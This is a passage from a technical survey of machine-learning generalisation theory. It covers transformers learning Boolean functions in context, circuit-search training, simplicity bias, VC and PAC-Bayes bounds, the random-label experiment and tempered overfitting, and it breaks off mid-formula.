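The transformers needed about as many examples as elimination to learn conjunctions and disjunctions. For 28 inputs, the counting bound is 708 examples in the standard setting, but elimination needs far fewer here because the input distribution is favourable. An irrelevant input stays in elimination's rule after ten positive examples only if it had the same value in all ten, which has probability 1/512. About 20 inputs are irrelevant, so after ten positive examples, or roughly 33 examples in all, elimination has found the exact rule about 96% of the time. The transformers were trained on this same distribution, so their success does not show that they would learn conjunctions from every distribution, as the PAC guarantee requires.

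Halfspaces were harder, partly because the examples contain less information. The inputs were uniform, so each example provides at most one bit, its label. It takes 44 bits to single out one of the 3^28 possible sets of weights, so even an ideal learner has little to spare with 69 labelled examples. But the fresh network did better than the transformer, so the transformer did not use all the information in the examples. (The figure for the fresh network is the best result from several widths, optimisers and learning rates, which makes it slightly too favourable.)

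A transformer trained only on these halfspaces also scored above 90% on conjunctions, higher than on the halfspaces. With inputs written as 1 and −1, a conjunction of eight literals is a halfspace with a cut-off of 7, but the cut-offs in training ranged from −3 to 3.

On parities, the transformers did little or no better than chance, although they had more than enough examples. Seventeen uniform examples are enough to identify a parity of three out of 20 inputs with more than 99% probability, and the transformers had 139. Transformers can also carry out nearest neighbour, which scores 81.7% on parities of two out of ten inputs. When trained on labels produced by nearest neighbour, they reproduced the labels perfectly, but training on parities did not lead them to this method. The gradients fell almost to zero after a few steps, which fits the earlier result that averages contain almost no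 information about which parity is correct, but Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

The researchers looked for a property that would predict which classes are easy to learn. The VC dimension does not, because it is the same for conjunctions and parities. The average correlation between two random rules from the class works better. It is about 95% for conjunctions, 51% for three-term formulas, 21% for majorities and close to 0 for parities. However, the researchers measured it on uniform inputs, where two random conjunctions agree about 98% of the time simply because both nearly always output no. This alone gives a correlation of about 96%. The measure also fails to separate halfspaces, at 0.6%, from parities, although the transformer scores 85% on halfspaces and about 50% on parities.

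### Examples chosen to teach

A teaching sequence is a shortest list of examples that only one rule in the class fits. For a conjunction of k literals, it has k + 2 examples. The first two make all k literals true, with the irrelevant inputs all 0 in one and all 1 in the other, which shows that those inputs do not matter. Each of the other k examples makes only one literal false, which shows that the literal is necessary.

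When Bhattamishra and colleagues began every sequence with a teaching sequence, in both training and testing, the transformers predicted all later labels almost perfectly, even for sparse parities. Each input in a sparse parity's teaching sequence has a single 1, at one of the relevant positions, so the rule can be read almost directly from the sequence. Networks trained from scratch by gradient descent on a conjunction's teaching sequence still made mistakes, because many networks fit those few examples and gradient descent may not find one that computes a conjunction.

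The method a transformer learns depends on its training sequences. Transformers trained on random examples of conjunctions could not exploit teaching sequences, and those trained only on teaching sequences did badly on random examples. A transformer trained on an equal mixture handled both kinds almost as well as transformers trained on one kind alone. Transformers did not need to see many conjunctions in training. When trained repeatedly on the same 4,096 sequences, they came close to perfect accuracy on new conjunctions, and making them deeper had almost no effect.

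The transformers still learned conjunctions when 10% of the labels were flipped during training. This does not show that they tolerate wrong labels as a statistical-query learner does, because the test sequences had only correct labels.

### Language models of 2023

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B, which had been trained on ordinary text. The prompt asked the model to learn a Boolean function, listed strings of 0s and 1s with their labels, and ended with an unlabelled string. For each class of functions and input size, they tried 100 random functions, with up to about 50 examples for strings of 5 or 7 bits and about 100 for strings of 15 bits.

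With 5 and 7 bits, all three models did at least as well as nearest neighbour on conjunctions and majorities. With 15 bits, only GPT-4 did better, and only slightly. The 5-bit and 7-bit tests measure generalisation only weakly, because a model could answer many questions by copying labels from the examples. There are only 32 strings of five bits, so after 45 uniformly random examples, about 76% of test strings have already appeared with their labels. For seven bits the figure is about 30%. Nearest neighbour also benefits from these repeats, so it is the more informative comparison. All three models are several generations old.

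Training on text seems to give a network some ability of this kind. The researchers took GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fixed its weights and trained only new input and output layers around it. On conjunctions it did better than nearest neighbour, though far worse than a fully trained transformer. A transformer with random fixed weights did little better than chance. Eight to ten of GPT-2's attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of the text to use, looked up the label of the most similar earlier input.

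### Searching for a circuit instead of following a gradient

Before each test, the transformers were trained on a huge number of related rules. A network that has only a few hundred examples of a single rule needs some other source of inductive bias. In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) build this bias into each neuron.

Every neuron in their networks is a strict halfspace, whose inputs x and output are all 1 or −1 and whose output is the sign of its weighted sum w·x. Ordinary gradient descent cannot train such neurons, because most small changes in the weights leave the output exactly the same. The squared weights of a neuron with M inputs must sum to M, and on every training example the neuron must satisfy

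|w·x| ≥ √(M/σ),

where σ is a small number that the user chooses.

This margin limits the neuron to at most σ relevant inputs, provided the training examples contain every combination of their values. Suppose s inputs are relevant, meaning that flipping any one of them can change the output, and let a be the smallest absolute value among their weights. Flipping the input with this smallest weight changes the sign of the sum for some setting of the other inputs, so those other inputs contribute between −a and a to the sum. One of the two values of the flipped input then gives a sum of absolute value at most a, so the margin is at most a. The squares of the s weights are each at least a² and add up to at most M, so a is at most √(M/s). The margin requirement therefore implies that s ≤ σ.

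Most of the paper's experiments use σ = 3, which means a neuron can only copy or negate one input or take the majority vote of three inputs, some of which may be negated. Every neuron also receives a constant input. If the constant is one of the three votes, the neuron computes the "and" or the "or" of the other two. A network of such neurons is a circuit of very short conjunctions, disjunctions and majorities.

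To train the network, the algorithm searches for a point z that satisfies two sets of conditions. Set A requires every neuron to obey its threshold rule and margin on every example, but lets each neuron use a separate copy of its weights and inputs for each example. Set B requires all these copies to agree with one another. It is easy to find the nearest point in either set, and the algorithm repeatedly replaces z with

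z + β(P_B(2P_A(z) − z) − P_A(z)),

where P_A and P_B give the nearest points in A and B and β is a step size. If z stops changing, the two projections in the formula are the same point. This point satisfies both sets, so its weights give a network that fits every example. No theorem guarantees that the search will get there.

Elser and Lal tested this on random five-layer circuits with 32-bit inputs and outputs. On average, half of the nodes copied a value from the layer below. The other nodes applied two-input "and" and "or" gates in one circuit and three-input majorities in another. With 128 training examples, the trained networks did badly on new strings. With 256 or more, their accuracy on new strings approached 100% within a million iterations.

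A standard network trained by gradient descent on 256 examples of the majority circuit fitted its training data perfectly but got only 74% of the output bits right on new strings. This figure overstates what the network learned, since some output bits are nearly constant or depend on one another. It got all 32 bits right less than once in 400 attempts. Smaller training batches did not help. A network whose neurons had strict yes-or-no outputs, trained with an approximate gradient on 512 examples, got 85% of the bits right.

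The jump between 128 and 256 examples agrees with a counting argument. Elser and Lal estimate that circuits of this kind compute about 2^1,868 different functions. The majority circuit's output carries about 14.2 bits per example, so about 132 examples should be enough to single out the right function. The same estimate gives 176 for the circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The PAC counting bound for 2^1,868 functions is about 26,000 examples, if any wrong output bit counts as an error. This bound is much higher because it allows for wrong circuits that agree with the true one on nearly 95% of inputs, whereas most wrong circuits fail on almost every random string.

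The comparison with gradient descent varies both the algorithm and the class of networks searched. The constraint method searched networks with the same depth, width and gates as the circuit that produced the data, while the standard network had no such restriction. But simply adding the restriction to gradient descent does not work. On a simpler task, the researchers reduced every neuron to its three largest weights after each step, and the network got at most 66% of the bits right even on its training data. A smaller class needs fewer examples but can be harder to search, as with halfspaces whose weights must be 0 or 1.

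That simpler task was Rule 30, a cellular automaton in which each of 16 cells in a ring takes a new value that depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Gradient descent succeeded with a milder bias, a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most of them towards zero. The paper's main text reports 100% accuracy on new inputs with 96 training examples, but its supplement reports 98.8% with 96 examples and 100% with 160. The network first fitted the training data, then suddenly found the rule much later, as the penalty fell. When the task was to predict two steps of the automaton instead of one, gradient descent struggled even to fit the training data.

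### What truth-table generalisation guarantees

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, also learn a circuit, but they prove a bound on its truth-table error, the fraction of all 2^n possible inputs on which the learned rule is wrong. This equals the PAC error only when inputs are drawn uniformly. For a conjunction of k literals, a rule that always answers "no" has a truth-table error of 1/2^k, so the guarantee means little for long conjunctions.

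The method relies on the influence of an input, which is the probability that flipping it changes the label:

1. Estimate the influence of each input from pairs of training examples that differ only in that input.
2. Keep the K inputs with the highest influence, group the examples by their values on these inputs, and give each group its majority label.
3. Use Espresso, a program for simplifying logic circuits, to find a short formula of "and", "or" and "not" that matches these labels.
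4. Treat the remaining mistakes as a new rule to learn, repeat the steps above, and flip the earlier prediction wherever the new formula outputs yes.
5. Convert the final circuit into a neural network that gives the same output on every Boolean input.

The conversion needs no training. If s of the r literals in a conjunction are true, then

max(0, s − r + 1) − max(0, s − r)

is 1 when s = r and 0 otherwise, so two rectified linear units compute the conjunction. Since the circuit specifies every part of the network, its users can read off what each part computes.

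Suppose that the mistakes left at every stage depend on at most k of the n inputs. With m examples and R stages, the truth-table error is then, with high probability, at most

C√(R(2^k + k ln(en/k) + ln(R/δ))/m)

for some constant C. The theorem also assumes that the learner uses fresh examples at each stage, that its estimates of influence are accurate, and that the influences of relevant and irrelevant inputs are clearly separated. It covers every rule on k inputs, whether conjunction, halfspace or parity, and the term 2^k is the price of treating them all alike. A majority vote over all n inputs gets no useful bound, because k is then n.

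The assumption about influence is strong. In a conjunction of k literals, flipping a relevant input matters only if the other k − 1 literals are true, so its influence is 1/2^(k−1). In a parity, every relevant input has influence 1, and a single pair of examples that differ only in that input reveals it. The method can therefore identify parities that learners restricted to averages fail to learn, but it needs such pairs. Among m random examples with n inputs, there are on average about m²/2^(n+1) pairs that differ only in a given input. For 12 inputs and 1,000 examples this is 122 pairs. For 23 inputs and 4,000 examples it is about one, and for 100 inputs it would take more than 10^15 examples to expect one pair. The theorem that bounds the error in estimating influence avoids this difficulty by assuming that the learner receives such pairs directly.

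In the experiments, each rule depended on a few randomly chosen inputs, and a coin toss set the label for each combination of their values. About half the labels were yes, so a constant answer scored only slightly above 50%. The table shows results, averaged over 20 runs, for four settings in which the rule depends on eight inputs.

| Inputs | Examples | Inputs kept per stage (K) | Circuit method | Network trained by gradient descent |
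|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 4,000 | 6 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |

In the first row, K equals the number of relevant inputs, so one stage can capture the whole rule. A thousand examples leave about 2% of the 256 combinations unseen, and any learner is wrong on about half of these because the labels are random. The highest expected accuracy is therefore about 99%, which the circuit method reaches. In the third row, K is too small and gradient descent does much better. In the last row, only about one pair is available for estimating each input's influence.

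### Simplicity bias

Ordinary networks have no such restriction on their rules, yet they often generalise. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues looked for an inductive bias in untrained networks. They drew the weights at random many times and recorded which Boolean function of seven inputs the network computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises their argument that networks generalise well because real data also tend to have simple descriptions.

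Seven Boolean inputs give 128 possible strings, so a function is a list of 128 labels, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). A function's complexity K is roughly the length of its list after compression, so repetitive lists have low K. For example, the list for the rule "x7" alternates between 0 and 1, and the list for a conjunction of all seven inputs is 127 zeros and a single 1. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function chosen uniformly at random is almost always complex.

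A preference for simple functions in untrained networks does not show that this preference causes trained networks to generalise. To test the link, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied the strength of the preference. They used a network with ten layers of 40 units and tanh activations, a smooth version of a threshold. If the random weights have a larger standard deviation, the bias towards simple functions becomes weaker. The experiment had four steps:

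1. Draw the weights 10^8 times and record how often each function, and each level of complexity, comes up. These frequencies are the prior, the network's preferences before it sees any data.
2. Choose a target function and train the network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it makes no mistakes. Repeat this from 1,000 random starting points, and test each result on the other 64 inputs.
3. Predict the outcome from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after training should be its prior probability divided by the total for all functions that fit the training data, or zero if it does not fit.
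4. Compare the predicted distribution of complexity with that of the functions that training found.

The researchers could not list every function that fits the data, so they approximated step 3. For each level of complexity, they took the functions closest to the target and calculated (1 − e)^m, the probability used in the PAC proof for finite classes that a function with error e fits all m training examples. They multiplied this by the prior probability of that complexity to get the prediction.

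With a standard deviation of 1, the prior was nearly flat across levels of complexity, because each complex function was less likely than each simple one by a factor that almost exactly cancelled the larger number of complex functions. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so few of them that most draws were complex.

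Both networks fitted the 64 training examples perfectly, but on simple targets the strongly biased one made far fewer mistakes on the remaining inputs. A learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the data did no better than guessing. On very complex targets, all three learners did badly. Predictions from the prior reproduced the main trends in the training results for both networks and across training set sizes. This comparison tests how complex the learned functions are, not which ones they are, so the agreement is fairly coarse.

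Mingard and colleagues also connected the result to PAC bounds by discarding every function above a complexity limit. They used 100 training inputs. Once the limit was high enough to include the target, the error of the learner without bias rose roughly linearly as they raised the limit further. The counting bound predicts this, because ln|H| grows in proportion to the limit. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed. The counting bound treats all functions in the class alike, and a bound that gives more weight to short rules can be tighter.

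Several points weaken the conclusion. A bias towards simplicity helps only if the target is simple, by the no-free-lunch argument. The measured relation between probability and complexity is only an upper bound, so complex functions must be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. Standard networks fail to learn the parity of all inputs once there are many inputs, even though it has a one-line description, so a short description does not guarantee that a network can learn a function. Changing the standard deviation alters both the prior and the starting point of training, so the experiment cannot completely separate the architecture's bias from the effects of the training path.

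### Architecture or gradient descent

If the architecture supplies the bias, random weights that fit the training data should generalise about as well as weights found by gradient descent. Guess and check tests this by drawing random weights until some setting fits the data. It is far too slow for large networks, but it separates the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent, because it uses the data only to reject weights that do not fit.

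Experiments conflict on whether guess and check generalises as well as gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) review the dispute in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods generalised about equally well, and that guess and check improved with network width. Peleg and Hein argued that other factors had distorted that comparison. In their own experiments, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks, and extra width helped only gradient descent.

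Alexander and colleagues studied the question in a setting simple enough for proofs, where the task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The true matrix has low rank, so all its entries can be generated from a few row and column patterns. The learner represents its answer as a product of several weight matrices, like a network without activation functions, or puts a simple activation such as tanh between the matrices.

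They proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. In a very wide network, each entry of the product is a sum of many small random terms, and the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Weights that fit the measurements therefore give no information about what was not measured. Earlier researchers had proved that gradient descent generalises well in such settings, so good generalisation here depends on the algorithm, not just the architecture.

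Adding depth has the opposite effect. In networks without activation functions and with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, guess and check generalises better as layers are added, and perfectly in the limit of infinite depth. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so in deep networks the random draw already favours the simple matrices that generalise well on this task. In the accompanying experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth tested.

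These theorems are about matrices and don't directly cover Boolean functions, but they suggest why the Boolean experiments might favour the architecture. Mingard and colleagues used a deep and fairly narrow network, the shape for which guess and check does best on matrices. An experiment on Boolean functions could test whether the same pattern holds by varying width and depth separately and comparing guess and check with gradient descent at each size.

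## Networks that can fit random labels

The PAC bounds hold for any class of rules, so they cover neural networks once the VC dimension is known. In the late 1980s this looked like a way to calculate how much data a network needs. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, did the calculation for networks in which every neuron is a halfspace.

### Counting weights

Suppose the network has N neurons and W weights, counting each neuron's cut-off as a weight. Take m examples and go through the neurons in order, starting nearest the input. A neuron with w weights can label m points in at most (em/w)^w ways, and the labels it gives help to determine the inputs of later neurons. The number of ways in which the whole network can label the examples is therefore at most the product of these counts, which is at most

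(Nem/W)^W.

This is less than 2^m when m = 2W log₂(eN), so the VC dimension is below that value and grows little faster than the number of weights. Baum and Haussler concluded that a network with at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of its training examples right has error at most ε, with near certainty, if

m ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε).

For a network with 100 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, W is 1,021 and the formula gives 5.8 million examples at ε = 0.05. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too large. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or about 20,000 examples here. They noted that this matches a rule of thumb from the engineer Bernard Widrow, who recommended ten times as many examples as weights for 90% accuracy. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any learner needs on the order of W/ε examples for some distribution.

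Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units, and their VC dimension also grows with depth. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network with W weights and L layers lies between

c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W

for some constants c and C. Take a network with 500 inputs, four hidden layers of 500 units and one output, which has about a million weights. Their explicit formula limits its VC dimension to 69 million. The classical bound for consistent rules that Høgsgaard quotes then gives 31 billion examples for 5% error with 99% confidence.

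Better proofs could not reduce this to a practical number for every network of that size. Bartlett and colleagues construct networks whose VC dimension far exceeds the number of weights, because a single weight can store many labels in its binary digits. Each input selects one weight in the first layer and one of its digits, which the later layers read out. With a million weights in 28 layers, their construction can store 50 digits in each of 892,168 weights, so its VC dimension is at least 44.6 million. By the lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, any learner for this class needs at least 27.9 million examples on some distribution.

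### The random-label experiment

People routinely train networks of this size on far fewer examples. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard networks on it twice, once with the true labels and once after replacing every label with a random category. They kept the architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings the same. The table gives results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

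| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

The networks memorised the randomly labelled training set, but their test accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as guessing, because random labels contain no pattern to learn. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. The networks also fitted images made entirely of random pixels.

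Zhang and colleagues prove that even a small network, with one hidden layer and 2m + n weights, can fit any labels on m different inputs of n numbers each. All m hidden units share the same n input weights, chosen so that every input gets a different weighted sum. Each unit has its own cut-off, placed so that the input with the smallest sum switches on one unit, the next smallest switches on two, and so on. The output weights can then be set in the same order, each one fitting one more example. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, this takes 103,072 weights.

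A bound that depends only on the class of rules and the number of examples, and holds for every distribution, must also hold for random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points for the Inception network, so the bound cannot guarantee a smaller gap. The class and the number of examples are the same with the true labels, so the bound still allows a gap of 90 points, although the actual gap was 14. The VC dimension gives a bound of this kind. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best rule in a class can match random labels. They also rule out uniform stability as an explanation of generalisation. Uniform stability measures how much the output changes when one example changes, and it depends only on the training algorithm, not on the labels.

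No consistent learner of conjunctions could fit random labels like this. A fixed conjunction matches m random labels with probability 1/2^m, and there are about 2^158.5 conjunctions over 100 inputs. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fits 200 random labels is at most about 3 in 10 trillion. On uniformly random inputs, elimination would delete every literal after about twenty examples labelled yes. It would then always output yes and be wrong on about half of its training data. A conjunction that fits 1,000 examples is therefore strong evidence that the labels follow a pattern close to it, but one of these networks fitting 50,000 examples is not, because it would have fitted any labels.

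### Weighting the rules

The counting proof for finite classes divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules, but the union bound only requires the shares to add up to at most δ. Suppose we fix a binary description of every rule before seeing any data, and no description is the beginning of another. A random sequence of coin tosses starts with a given b-bit description with probability 1/2^b. It can start with at most one description, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. A rule with a b-bit description can therefore have the share δ/2^b.

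Call such a rule bad if its error is greater than (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. It fits m random examples with probability at most

e^(−(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))) = δ/2^b.

Adding this up over all bad rules gives at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the sample and has a description of b bits thus satisfies

err(h) ≤ (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle that simple explanations are preferable. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published an early version in 1987. The bound for a particular rule depends on the length of its description and not on the size of the class, so the class may be infinite and may contain a rule for every possible labelling.

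Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the true conjunction uses five of them. We can describe the conjunction by giving the number of literals, which takes log₂ 1,001 or about 10 bits, then the set of inputs, which takes about 43 bits, and finally which of them are negated, which takes 5 bits. The total is about 58 bits, and the bound reaches 5% error with 99% confidence after 895 examples. If we instead count all conjunctions over 1,000 inputs, the bound requires 22,065 examples.

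The learner has to output a short rule to benefit, and elimination may not. If 500 literals remain, the description takes about 1,500 bits, and the bound after 895 examples is above 100%. Finding the shortest conjunction that fits is NP-hard, but David Haussler showed in 1988 that a greedy search comes close:

1. Run elimination to get a list of candidate literals.
2. Choose the candidate that is false in the most negative examples, and set those examples aside.
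3. Repeat step 2 with the remaining negative examples until none is left.

If some conjunction of k literals fits the data, those k literals together rule out all the negative examples, so at every step at least one of them rules out at least 1/k of those that remain. After t steps, fewer than s·e^(−t/k) of the s negative examples are left, so the search ends with at most k ln s literals, rounded up. For k = 5 and 1,000 inputs, about 4,250 examples are enough, because the output then has at most 42 literals. The number of examples needed grows with k but only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs, as with Winnow.

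Baum and Haussler proved a similar result for networks. If most of the weights are zero after training, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how many non-zero weights remain and grows only logarithmically with the size of the original network.

### From conjunctions to networks

A file that stores a trained network is a description of it, so the file's size gives an Occam bound on the network's error. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a million weights take 32 million bits, and the bound for 50,000 examples is about 44,400%. It falls below 100% only if the file is smaller than about 9 kilobytes, and below 5% only if it is smaller than about 450 bytes. A useful bound therefore depends on how far the trained network can be compressed without losing its accuracy.

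Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, avoided writing a file at all. If many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well, a description need not specify one of them exactly. PAC-Bayes bounds make this precise. Choose a distribution P over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution Q afterwards. The classifier draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average training error ê and true error e satisfy

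ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P, and it replaces b ln 2 as the penalty for the rule. It is small when Q is broad and close to P.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. They centred P on the random starting weights. For Q, they started from the trained weights, added random noise to each, and used gradient descent to adjust the weights and the amounts of noise to minimise the bound. Each bound holds with probability 96.5%.

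| Hidden layers and labels | Weights | VC dimension at most | KL(Q‖P) | Test error with noisy weights | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 26 million | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 201,131 | 50.3% | above 100% |

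The bound's penalty for the first network is equivalent to a message of about 7,400 bits, although the network has 471,000 weights. With random labels the penalty is 39 times as large, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. The bound therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same VC dimension. It is still several times the measured error, and it applies to the network with noisy weights, whose test error is about twice that of the ordinary trained network.

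Other researchers compressed the network directly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first meaningful bounds for networks of practical size, and described them as far from tight. According to that paper, a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would get a sharp bound if it fitted into 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of what its compression achieved. The arithmetic confirms this. When a rule makes training errors, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the Occam bound with

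err(h) ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

With about 1.28 million training images, the square-root term is 26 percentage points, so the bound would be 36%, compared with a test error of 30%.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the network compressible from the start of training. They set its weights to θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a fixed list of random starting weights and P is a fixed random matrix (unrelated to the distribution above), and trained only w, a short list of numbers. Nobody has to transmit θ₀ or P, because they do not depend on the data. During training they also rounded w to a few learned values, and afterwards they encoded common values with fewer bits than rare ones. The table gives their upper bounds on the error.

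| Images | Error of guessing | Prior fixed before seeing data | Prior chosen with part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column look much better, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that they explain less. Training on part of the data produces a good network, and the remaining examples then work like an ordinary test set. They showed this by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the remaining examples alone, which gave bounds as good as those from earlier work with data-dependent priors. The bounds in the third column do depend on structure in the images. Shuffling the pixels makes them worse, and starting from weights trained on other images makes them better.

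### Is generalisation still a mystery?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses results like these to argue that the random-label experiment never required a new theory. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity penalise a class for everything it could fit, whereas the Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds penalise only the rule that the learner outputs. Wilson recommends "soft inductive biases", which keep a very flexible class and add a preference for simple rules within it.

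His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve, because the penalty discourages high powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the results of the experiment with partly random labels on CIFAR-10. It fits the training images perfectly, and its test accuracy falls steadily as the share of random labels rises. Neither model is a deep network, so the ability to fit noise and still generalise is not unique to deep learning.

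Wilson also reports that researchers have extended the bounds to language models with billions of weights, by allowing for dependence between neighbouring words and for a loss with no upper limit. These bounds can become tighter as models grow, because larger trained models often compress to smaller files. Wilson quotes the 16.6% for CIFAR-10 as evidence of how tight such bounds can be, but that figure relies on using part of the data to choose the prior. Otherwise the bound is 58.2%, which is much better than guessing but far above the error of a good network.

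A low bound does not by itself explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, analysed the compression bounds and found that the training error of the compressed network accounts for much of their value. As the number of training images grows, this training error rises towards the test error, while the complexity term KL(Q‖P) stays almost flat. In their view, the bounds are tight because the compressed network makes many training mistakes. The original network makes almost none, so the bounds describe a cruder network than the one that needs explaining.

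They also tested other measures computed from trained weights, and many were unstable. For a network trained on images of clothing, changing one optimiser setting raised the path norm, a measure of the size of the weights, from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, while the test error barely changed. A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier but gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, which is much harder.

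The measure that did best in their comparison ignores training. It is based on the probability p that random weights fit the training data, which is the kind of preference that Mingard and colleagues measured on Boolean functions. If Q is the prior P restricted to the weights that fit, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p), and the PAC-Bayes bound gives an average error of at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(m/δ))/(m − 1).

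This bound ranked the image datasets correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as the training set grew. However, Zhang and Louis estimated p with a Gaussian process, which approximates an extremely wide network and cannot capture the features that a real network learns from the data. The bound also does not account for the choice of optimiser.

Compression bounds do not explain why training finds compressible networks. Dziugaite and Roy suggested that gradient descent ends up in large regions of good weights, but left it to others to prove that it must. Wilson says it is an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He thinks the optimiser matters little and cites guess-and-check experiments, but later experiments, described in the previous section, cast doubt on their results.

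Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, answer part of this question without compression, for networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1. Suppose a network with W₀ hidden units can label every input correctly with some margin. Then, for a fixed number of inputs and a fixed error, any sufficiently wide network that minimises the usual training loss generalises if the number of examples is at least of order W₀². Extra width does no harm because a wider network can contain many copies of the small one, so its margins grow in proportion to its width, which offsets the equal growth in its capacity for fitting noise. Random labels do not contradict the theorem, because only a large W₀ could represent them. The theorem assumes that training reaches the minimum or close to it.

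### Fitting data with some wrong labels

Real data sets usually contain a few wrong labels, and a network that fits its training data perfectly fits those too. A single wrong label can be disastrous for elimination. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that the damage is limited for certain deep networks.

Their networks consist of threshold neurons with weights of 0 or 1. A smaller network of the same kind, the teacher, produces the labels, and random noise then flips each label with probability η. The learner outputs either the smallest network of a given depth that fits all the noisy labels or a random one, drawn uniformly from all settings of the weights that fit. In both cases, as the number of examples grows, the expected error on fresh noisy labels approaches

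2η(1 − η).

With 10% noise this error is 18%, while the teacher's would be 10%. The earlier formula for random noise, η + (1 − 2η)e, implies that the learned network disagrees with the teacher on 10% of inputs, so it is wrong about as often as the training labels were. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because the result is worse than the best possible rule but much better than guessing.

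The proof is an Occam argument about the cost of memorising the noise. To list which of m labels are wrong takes about m·H(η) bits, where

H(η) = −η log₂ η − (1 − η) log₂(1 − η),

or 0.47 bits per example for 10% noise. Harel and colleagues had to show that a threshold network can memorise the flips with about that many weights. They used a generator that expands a short string of bits, the seed, into a long table with one entry for each possible input. The demand that the table have the right entries at the m training inputs is a conjunction of m literals over the entries. They constructed a generator that, for every conjunction, has a seed whose table satisfies it, with seeds long enough only for the number of flips in question. A network with 14 layers can compute any requested entry of the table. Two more layers combine this entry with the teacher's output and flip the label where necessary.

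The existence of this network means that random weights fit the data with a probability of roughly 2^(−mH(η)) or more, if the number of neurons is small compared with m. The PAC-Bayes bound with zero training error then limits the average error to about

1 − 2^(−H(η)),

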